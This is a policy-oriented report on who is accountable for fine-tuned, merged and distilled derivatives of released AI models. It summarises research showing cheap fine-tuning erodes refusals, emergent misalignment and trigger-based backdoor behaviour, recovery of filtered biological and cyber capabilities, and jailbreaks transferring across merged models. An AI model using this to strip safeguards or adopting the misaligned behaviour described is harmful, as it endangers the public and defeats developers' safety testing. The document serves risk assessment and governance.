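# Accountability for fine-tuned, merged and distilled derivatives of released AI models

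## What counts as a derivative model, and who is involved in making one

A derivative model is an AI model that someone makes from another model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) or by training on another model's outputs. Derivatives are common because training a model from scratch is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an existing model to legal drafting, medical notes or a minority language costs far less. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which further training typically cost under 1% of the original training.

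Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models, held 1.86 million of them when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped the site as a set of family trees, each with a base model at its root. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models adapted with a set of worked examples accounted for 21% of downloads there, and models trained further on large bodies of general text accounted for 16%. About 7% of downloads were of models that had been modified at least twice.

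Developers of the most capable models test them for severe risks before release, and regulators have mostly focused on those developers. Accountability becomes a problem when someone else changes the model, because the tests were run on a different model from the one in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be held accountable when someone modifies a freely downloadable model for harmful purposes. It is often just as unclear who should check a model after a well-intentioned change.

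### Weights, training and compute

The models in this report are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that represents its strength. A large language model has billions of weights. The term "parameters" also covers a few other learned numbers, but for most purposes the two terms are interchangeable.

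Training sets the weights. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, and gives the model its broad knowledge. In the second stage, post-training, the developer shapes how the model uses that knowledge, for example by training it on good answers or rewarding correct solutions to math problems.

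Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The model performs about two to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. One example in the guidelines is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

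The European Commission offers the formula only for large "dense" language models of the standard transformer design, which use all their weights for every token. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so applying the formula to their full parameter count gives too high a figure. A developer can instead work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Both methods give estimates, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

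### Safeguards, and the difference between open-weight and closed models

Safeguards are training and controls meant to make a model refuse or fail at harmful tasks. Some are built into the weights. A developer may train the model to decline requests for help with chemical weapons, or may remove dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. Other safeguards are in the software around the model, such as filters that scan requests and answers, monitoring for abuse, identity checks, and the ability to close an account.

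A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Outsiders send it requests through a website or an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and the developer can run filters, monitor the traffic and change the model at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, copy and alter the weights and run them on their own machines. The developer usually doesn't release the training data or training code, though people often call these models open source.

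The distinction determines which safeguards remain after someone downloads a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who runs a model on their own computer can trivially switch off the external filters. Only the safeguards in the weights come with the download, and enough further training can undo those too.

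Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

### Fine-tuning, merging and distillation

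Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or tasks. The modifier may supply examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Fine-tuning requires the weights, but some developers of closed models sell it as a service. The customer sends the data, and the developer runs the training and keeps the weights.

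Merging makes a new model by arithmetic on the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging each weight with its counterpart. It requires the complete weights of each model, and the models normally need the same internal layout so that their weights have counterparts. It requires no training data and very little compute.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer typically asks the teacher many questions and trains the student to reproduce the answers. Distillation needs only the outputs, so it also works on closed models, and the student receives none of the teacher's weights. If the student is an existing open-weight model rather than a new one, a single training run both fine-tunes the student and distills the teacher.

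The outer boundary of what counts as a derivative is partly a matter of choice. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg (2025) arrange the ways of customising a model on a scale. At the low end, a user writes careful prompts, adjusts how random the answers are, or connects the model to a company's documents. Fine-tuning is near the top and distillation is at the very top. The lower steps can change what a product does, sometimes a great deal, but they fall outside the definition of a derivative because they leave the weights unchanged and produce no new model. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware, falls within the definition because it produces a new set of weights from an old one.

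### The parties

The original developer is the organisation that trained and released the model from which others make derivatives. A modifier is anyone else who fine-tunes, merges or otherwise changes it. Modifiers range from individuals and university groups to multinational companies, and a few mean harm. Most do work that the original developer could not do, because, as Williams and colleagues note, a large AI company is unlikely to have the staff or specialist knowledge to adapt its model to every trade.

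A model hub is a website, such as Hugging Face, where people publish and download models. A hub may hold the only public record of a model's lineage, meaning which models it came from. A derivative's parents are the model or models it was made from directly.

Finally, a firm builds the model into a product, such as a customer-service assistant or a coding tool. That firm may never access or change the weights, but the public uses the model through its product. One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops models, offers fine-tuning of them and runs a store for applications that use them.

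### Why an assessment of the original may not hold for the derivative

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show compliance with the AI Act. It sets out the steps of a risk assessment for the most capable models. The developer lists the severe risks the model might pose and writes scenarios for each. For a biological weapon, a scenario would describe who might attempt an attack and at which stage the model could help. The developer then gathers information that does not depend on the model, tests the model itself, works out how the harm could occur and estimates the size of the risk. Finally, it decides whether that risk is acceptable.

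The tests are of two main kinds. Capability evaluations measure what the model can do on fixed sets of problems, such as finding flaws in software. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and search for ways past the safeguards. Many developers publish the results in a model card, a document that also describes the model's purpose and limits. This evidence is incomplete even for the original model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the team had little time or access.

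All of this testing applies to one set of weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model that passed can have derivatives that would have failed, and that no mechanism ensures anyone evaluates those derivatives before people use them. Williams and colleagues describe two ways a modification can raise the risk. It can make the model more capable, as when a security firm trains a model to find and repair software flaws and an attacker can use the same skill to exploit them. It can also weaken the safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can erode a model's safety training. Safety also depends on the system around a model. A developer may have judged a closed model safe partly because of its filters, which a student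 model trained on its outputs does not inherit.

The original assessment still has some value after a model is modified. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, so if a model knew little about dangerous pathogens at release, a short fine-tune on customer-service transcripts is unlikely to have taught it much more. The old tests remain decent evidence on that point, but are much weaker evidence on whether the model still refuses what it used to refuse. Tse and colleagues observe that flaws in a popular parent model spread to everything built on it, and that a later correction reaches only the modifiers who choose to adopt it.

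A modifier may know little about how the original developer trained the model, and may not notice that a safeguard has been lost. The original developer cannot foresee every change that others will make. Hacker and Holweg therefore want the original developer to test the base model under general conditions and the modifier to test the adapted model in its intended use. They add that keeping a copy of the base model helps in assigning blame, because testers can run the same prompt through both versions and see whether the base model already gave the harmful answer.

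### An invented chain, from firm A to firm E

Suppose firm A trains an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the approximation above, its training compute is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A tests the model, writes a model card and uploads the weights to a hub. A has tested the model as released, but may not have tested what it could become after other people train it further.

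Firm B downloads the weights and fine-tunes them for its own business. Each billion tokens of extra training takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, one fifteen-thousandth of the compute A used. EU guidance treats a modifier as responsible for the new model only if the modification uses more than one third of the original compute. B presumably checks that the model has become better at B's work before publishing it, but no one may have checked whether it still declines the requests that A trained it to decline.

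C, a hobbyist, averages the weights of B's model with those of another fine-tune of A's model, made by someone B has never heard of, and uploads the result. Both parents of the merged model descend from A's. A and B may not know it exists, and C may have run one public benchmark or no tests at all. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes attribution and accountability weakening each time someone modifies and re-uploads a model, and C's upload is the third in this line. A company that builds C's model into a product may run its own tests, or it may rely on the model card that A wrote for the original model.

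Firm E runs a closed model, which it has tested together with its filters and monitoring. Firm D buys access to the model, collects a great many of its answers and trains a smaller model on them. D has not changed anyone's model, so the word "modifier" hardly fits it, and a rule that attaches duties to modification could miss D altogether. E has no access to D's weights, and D knows only what E has published about its tests. Those tests were of E's own model, so D may release a model that nobody has tested.

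## How fine-tuning changes what a model can and will do

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards and add to its capabilities. Refusals are easy to damage, often by accident and with a small amount of harmless data. Large gains in dangerous capability usually take more work and better data, although some experiments in biology needed very little.

### The methods

In supervised fine-tuning, the modifier collects example requests paired with the answers they want. Training then works as it does in pre-training, but it uses far less text, and usually only errors on the answer count. The model learns whatever the answers have in common, which can include patterns the modifier never noticed.

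Reinforcement learning needs only a program or another model that can score each attempt at a task, not written answers. One standard method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. *Mastermind* (2026) explains that a newer method, GRPO, drops that network and compares several attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25. The successes then count as +0.75 and the failures as −0.25, before a further scaling step. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so this kind of training works only on tasks where the model already succeeds some of the time.

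Both methods can adjust every weight, but many modifiers use a cheaper technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

new weights = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The modifier chooses the rank r, which is small, and trains r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many.

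Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers. Each layer's attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, has two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices and two 4,096 by 1,024 matrices. Applying rank-16 LoRA to all of these matrices trains about 13.6 million numbers, or 0.17% of the model's 8 billion. The modifier can publish these numbers as a small separate file, called an adapter, or add BA to W and publish a complete set of weights. A small adapter can still change behavior a great deal. Most of the experiments below used LoRA.

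### How harmless data weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) reported that fine-tuning on ordinary, useful data could undo a model's safety training. Their datasets included Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, ran a much larger test on newer models. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. Repeats with different random seeds brought the total to 138 fine-tuned models. The standard run used only 1,600 examples. Each model then received 288 harmful requests, and two other language models judged its answers. In 84 of the 138 models, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose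 by at least 10 percentage points.

| Model and method | Compliance with harmful requests before | Fine-tunes that raised it by 10 points or more | Compliance after those fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
| Ministral-8B, LoRA | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo-2-13B, LoRA | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
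| Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% |
| Qwen3-32B, LoRA | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, LoRA | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 0.7% | 9 of 9 | 54–84% |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights | 3.1% | 9 of 9 | 41–71% |

The effect on refusals depended on the kind of data. Among the seven models other than Qwen3-30B-A3B, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of programming instructions in 15. Math word problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, though the math problems raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points.

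The evidence suggests that a modifier can't tell whether a dataset is safe just by looking at it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on a collection of math problems, but Cao and colleagues found almost none with the same collection. Differences in training settings or safety tests may explain the conflict. Chance also plays a part, since Cao and colleagues found that runs differing only in random seed varied by a median of 5 points in harmful compliance, and by as much as 26. A modifier who repeats a run that somebody else found harmless still needs to test the result.

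The amount of training involved is tiny. Even at a generous 500 tokens per example, 1,600 examples come to 800,000 tokens, whereas Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. A change this small will not register under a rule that counts training compute. Much of the damage also came early. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed step by step, compliance rose by 22 points in total, 9 of them in the first eighth of the training.

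Fine-tuning is also cheap. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o-mini through the company's own service cost $17.42 for the Alpaca dataset and $37.95 for Dolly. The service's log recorded a safety evaluation of the new model, and the paper takes its results as a sign that OpenAI had built in safeguards. A company that runs the training can check every derivative before the customer uses it, which the original developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

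Models fine-tuned to follow instructions apparently still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but they act on that distinction less reliably. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple statistical classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They fitted the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models. Just before the answer begins, harmful requests had shifted toward the harmless side, and they had shifted furthest in the models that complied most. Repair may therefore only require getting the model to refuse based on that distinction again, which should be easier than reteaching the distinction itself. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

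### When narrow training changes behavior broadly

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to people who asked for nothing harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, some of them asserting that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% with the later GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

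Some of their other experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers suggest that the intent implied by the training examples matters more than the code. If so, a security firm that trains a model on clearly labeled vulnerabilities runs less risk than a firm that trains on bad code without realizing it.

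The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a modifier who reran only the refusal tests might have found nothing wrong. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, and ordinary testing could easily miss this behavior.

The 20% rate came from eight questions that the researchers had selected. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became clearly more misaligned from the insecure code in both runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect grew with size across the models.

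Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link between a model's size and how much its bad behavior increased after training. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and discrimination. Their score is the rise in bad behavior as a share of the rise that was possible, so an increase from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not have seen a change above 200 billion. Their data was also much more varied than Schreiber and Goldstein's. Training on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions that most researchers use, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's result for smaller models. I would treat the effect of size as an open question for data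 other than insecure code.

The two newest models in the comparison, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. This could be a sign of progress, but Domingues and colleagues offer another possible explanation for Qwen3.8-27B: its design is unusual, and LoRA reached the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. They also found that the usual eight questions can miss a lot of bad behavior. Fine-tuning on one dataset of bad answers to math problems produced a score of zero on those questions but 0.31 on deception.

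Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early is enough to prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues, who had studied a 32-billion-parameter model, doubted that early stopping would be enough. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually grew as the model fitted its training data more closely, which gives some support to stopping early. They also produced misalignment by training on human-written chemistry answers from a public forum. Downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some.

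Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a persona, a character-like pattern of activity that exists in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking that pattern during training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects the persona explanation and finds that a model answers a question worse the closer its internal representation of the question is to the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the effect but finds it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Others had reported that models recover quickly when retrained on good examples, but this recovery largely disappeared when the researchers controlled for answer length.

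Nobody can yet reliably predict which fine-tunes will have this problem. Most ordinary ones probably won't, since nearly all the strong results come from data that was bad in some way. A modifier with data of mixed quality has more reason to test broadly.

### How much capability fine-tuning adds

Developers' safety assessments usually cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Specialised fine-tuning has produced measurable gains relevant to each.

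The clearest results are in cybersecurity. CyberGym is a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W et al., 2026) describes how a team of seven fine-tuned three open-weight Qwen models on 164,269 recorded attempts at coding and security tasks. The models' CyberGym scores improved by an average of 23.76%. One reached a success rate of 63.24% and ranked tenth on the public leaderboard on September 1, 2026, and each of the three ranked first among models of similar size.

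Smaller efforts have also worked. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) used only 486 recorded attempts, and its models beat strong baselines by up to 9.9% on benchmarks drawn from hacking contests. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a small security model's scores by 5.8 points on tracing vulnerabilities to their root causes and by 9.7 points on identifying attack techniques. The model's score also rose from 9.6% to 54.8% on a general test of multi-step questions that its training had not specifically covered. Some of that gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format, but the result shows that a modifier can't assume the gains will stay within the intended field.

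*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open-weight model on harmless answers from a stronger closed model narrowed the gap between them on hazardous chemistry tasks by about 40%.

Biology models allow a more controlled test, because some developers leave dangerous data out of pre-training. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned it on sequences from the excluded group. After 28.9 hours of computing on H100 chips, the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements of how mutations affect human viruses rose from 0.034 to 0.164. The correlation was still weak, but it approached that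 of a comparable model whose training had included such viruses.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained matching models with and without viral proteins, so they could measure exactly what filtering removed. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but left other performance largely intact. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost ability, for no more than about $80 for the largest model. By the approximation given earlier, that took at most 0.4% of the original training compute. These tests measure predictions about viruses, and producing a dangerous virus would require much more.

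Gains like these, which take little compute, are also common outside biology. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis of methods for improving a finished model, including fine-tuning and giving it tools. Most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

### Deliberate and accidental increases in risk

If a firm fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions and the model stops refusing some requests it used to refuse, the firm has increased risk by accident. A security firm that fine-tunes a model to find software flaws also increases risk by accident if the model helps attackers, although the firm wanted that capability and could have foreseen the misuse. Someone who fine-tunes a model specifically to answer dangerous requests increases risk on purpose.

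Routine testing helps when a model stops refusing by accident, because most modifiers would want to know. It does little about people who want the model to stop refusing. Companies that sell fine-tuning could inspect customers' data for signs of bad intent, but the data in Cao and colleagues' experiments contained none, and such signs can be hard to spot when they exist. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to act on harmful instructions. Companies that sell fine-tuning therefore have to test the resulting model as well as the data.

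There is little evidence so far on how much harm modifying models has caused. Williams and colleagues found few verified cases in which a modification led to a specific harm. They note that causation is hard to prove and that journalists rarely report whether someone had modified the model. Their most plausible examples are modified image generators that have made realistic deepfakes easier to produce.

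### Does a fine-tune add risk if the parent was already public?

The risk added by publishing a fine-tune of an open-weight model depends on what people could have done without it. A modifier may argue that publishing adds no risk because anyone could download the parent and do the same training, but that training requires more than the parent's weights.

The argument is strongest when a derivative has lost refusals. The parent model already has the knowledge, training is cheap, and suitable data is public, so a competent attacker gains almost nothing when a company accidentally publishes a model that refuses less. Someone who can download a model but can't train one gains more. The argument also leaves out ordinary users, who may rely on a product's refusals. For them, the relevant comparison is with the product they would otherwise have used.

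A capability that appears after fine-tuning may come from the released weights or from the new data. Wei and colleagues studied Evo 2, which was trained on filtered data, and found that its internal activity held useful signals about how mutations affect viruses even before fine-tuning. A simple classifier could extract these signals about as well as from a model trained without filtering, so to that extent the ability was already in the public weights. But when they fine-tuned Evo 2 on part of a virus family and tested it on a genus they had left out, it improved only slightly in one family and not at all in another, so the missing data mattered there. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models likewise performed worse until they received new data.

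So the modifier has to make the broader claim that the data and the skill were also within easy reach. This may well be true when the data is in a public database and the training costs $80, although Maiwald and colleagues caution that suitable data may not always be available and that some people lack the expertise. The claim fails when the data comes from private laboratory results or years of expert work. Li and colleagues built tens of thousands of environments for practicing security tasks. Anyone who wanted the same gains from the parent alone would have had to do comparable work, whereas with published weights they need only download the result. Li and colleagues also said they would release their training data, which would make the next such fine-tune easier and strengthen the next modifier's claim that it added little.

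Reinforcement learning depends on occasional success, and it can make a model reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time. How much this matters depends on how hard the results are to check. Suppose the parent succeeds at a task once in 100 attempts and the fine-tune succeeds half the time. If a computer can check the result, as with software that either works or doesn't, someone with the parent can run it 100 times and keep the success, so the fine-tune only saves them some computing. If checking one attempt takes weeks in a laboratory, only the fine-tune is of much use. Long training can also give a model new abilities, since success on easier tasks can bring harder ones within reach.

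The argument doesn't apply to a closed parent model that the modifier fine-tuned through the developer's service, because only the developer had the weights. For an open-weight parent, it is most convincing when the developer has already fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, tested the result and judged the risk acceptable. A modifier who uses better data or much more training than the developer did can't rely on that test.

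## How merging combines models and what happens to their safeguards

Someone who finds two useful fine-tunes of the same model can merge them without further training, and the merged model often has some of the skills of each. Whether it also refuses the requests they refused depends heavily on which models are merged. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they merged different models and tested the results in different ways.

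### The arithmetic of a merge

To average two parents A and B, the modifier picks a share a between 0 and 1 and calculates each weight as

merged weight = a × (A's weight) + (1 − a) × (B's weight)

A popular variant called SLERP follows a curve between the two models instead of a straight line. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on two fine-tunes of one small model and found almost identical results, because the weights were so similar that the curve was nearly straight.

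Other methods work with task vectors. A task vector is the list of changes that fine-tuning made to a base model, which here means the model from which both parents descend:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − base weights

The modifier adds the task vectors together, multiplies the total by a chosen strength λ and adds the result to the base:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (task vector of A + task vector of B)

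With two parents and λ = 0.5, this gives the plain average. A higher λ keeps more of each parent's changes. Three invented weights are enough to compare the methods:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tune A | 0.90 | −0.25 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tune B | 0.52 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Task vector of A | +0.40 | −0.05 | +0.30 |
| Task vector of B | +0.02 | +0.40 | −0.20 |
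| Merge by plain average | 0.71 | −0.025 | 0.15 |
| Merge by adding task vectors, λ = 1 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Merge by TIES, λ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Averaging roughly halves A's large change to weight 1, because B hardly moved that weight. On weight 3 the parents pulled in opposite directions, and the average ends up close to where the base started. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified both problems and proposed a method with three steps:

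1. Trim each task vector by setting its smallest changes to zero. The example keeps the largest two of three. In the researchers' tests, keeping only the largest 20% worked about as well as keeping everything.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative. For weight 3 the total is 0.30 − 0.20, which is positive.
3. Average only the changes that have the same sign as the total, and add the result to the base.

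B's change to weight 3 disappears completely. If B's refusals depended on that change, the merge would lose them.

*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, DARE, which deletes entries of each task vector at random and enlarges the remaining ones to compensate. For example, if it deletes half the entries, it doubles the rest. DARE-TIES combines this with the sign step from TIES.

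A merged model can still perform much worse than the fine-tunes it combines. In tests by Yadav and colleagues, fine-tunes of T5-Large, an older language model, averaged 88.8 on their own tasks. A single merged model averaged 59.6 with plain averaging and 76.9 with TIES, whose settings the researchers had tuned.

The modifier usually chooses the shares or λ by trial and error, building merges at several settings and keeping the one that does best on a set of test questions. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) also covers evolutionary searches, in which a program scores many recipes, varies the best ones and repeats. Such a search improves only what the questions measure, so a search for accuracy can end with a recipe that produces weak refusals.

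### Why merging needs a common ancestor but hardly any compute

Merging normally fails when the parents have no common ancestor, even if their layouts match, because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose one network's first unit detects dates and its second detects names, while another network has them the other way round. Both networks work, but if they are averaged, each of the two units half-detects dates and half-detects names. Song and Zheng explain that fine-tunes of one base avoid this problem because each unit starts with the same role in every fine-tune and largely keeps it.

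Fine-tunes also stay close to their base. Song and Zheng give a limit on how much plain averaging can hurt:

loss of the average − average loss of the parents ≤ (L / 8) × (distance between the parents)²

Loss is the model's error, and L limits how sharply that error can curve as the weights change. Doubling the distance between the parent models quadruples the error that merging could add. Models trained separately from scratch are usually far apart, so the formula guarantees very little for them. Even for closely related models, it covers only the kind of error being measured, so a merged model can remain fluent and accurate while refusing less often.

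A merge takes little compute because it needs only a few operations per weight and doesn't require running the model. In the invented chain of firms, C averages two 70-billion-parameter models, which takes one addition and one multiplication per weight, or 140 billion operations. Training a model of that size on a single token takes about 420 billion. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, point out that merging doesn't require a GPU, the kind of chip that developers use for training. Under a rule that counts training compute, C's merge, like a short fine-tune, would add almost nothing to the total. C also doesn't need to see the parents' training data, and may not know what the parents learned from it.

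### When refusals survive

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern about merging to 2024, when Hammoud and colleagues showed that one misaligned parent could make a merged model unsafe even if the other parents were aligned. Ma and colleagues later found a similar effect in newer models. They took versions of two models that someone had altered to stop refusing, and added their task vectors to the original models at a strength of 0.6. Compliance with 400 harmful requests rose from 20% to 46% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 17% to 31% in Llama-3.1-8B.

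Merges of models that refuse harmful requests look much safer, at least on simple tests. Zhe and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on five ordinary datasets and merged each model's fine-tunes in all ten possible pairs. The merges' average rate of compliance with plainly worded harmful requests was zero for both sizes of Llama 2 and at most 4% for the other four models. The individual fine-tunes had also continued to refuse. Other fine-tunes may not, since Cao and colleagues found that two of the same datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, often weakened refusals in newer models.

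Zhe and colleagues then tested the merges with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. A jailbreak developed on some merges of a base model usually worked on other merges of the same base, but much less often on merges of a different base. They conclude that the merges inherited weaknesses from their base. The same jailbreaks worked less well on individual fine-tunes, which the researchers take as evidence that merging itself contributes to the merges' vulnerability. The jailbreaks may also have worked less well on fine-tunes because they were developed on merges.

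Ma and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between plain requests and attacks. They built 120 merges from three base models, using four merging methods and five strengths, and adding either a math skill or the altered, non-refusing version. They tested a selection of these merges with fixed requests (the static test) and with a program that keeps searching for wording that gets past the refusal (the adaptive test). They counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed. The results below are for 50 requests, with the math skill added at a strength of 0.6.

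| Model | Compliance with fixed requests | Compliance under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmerged | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with math skill | 10% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmerged | 20% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with math skill | 6% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B, unmerged | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B with math skill | 64% | 54% |

On fixed requests the Qwen and Llama merges look about equally safe, but under attack the Qwen merge complied more than twice as often as the Llama merge. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 requests, but the difference was larger when the researchers tried six public jailbreak templates on each request. Gemma-2-9B with the math skill complied with 2% of fixed requests and 60% of requests placed in the templates.

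Merging did not cause most of this fragility. Unmerged Gemma complied with 64% of the requests in templates, slightly more than the merge did. The math skill did not make Qwen or Llama more vulnerable either, and their apparent improvement on fixed requests came largely from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral, whose refusals were already weak, got worse on fixed requests whichever skill the researchers added.

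The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. A merge whose parents all refuse blunt requests will usually refuse them too, and will usually be about as easy to jailbreak as its base. Adding a parent that doesn't refuse makes the merge comply more often, even with blunt requests. Ma and colleagues found that the merging method made little difference, but each of their merges added only one task vector to its own base, so TIES had no conflicts to resolve. Their results are weaker evidence about merges of two or more specialised models.

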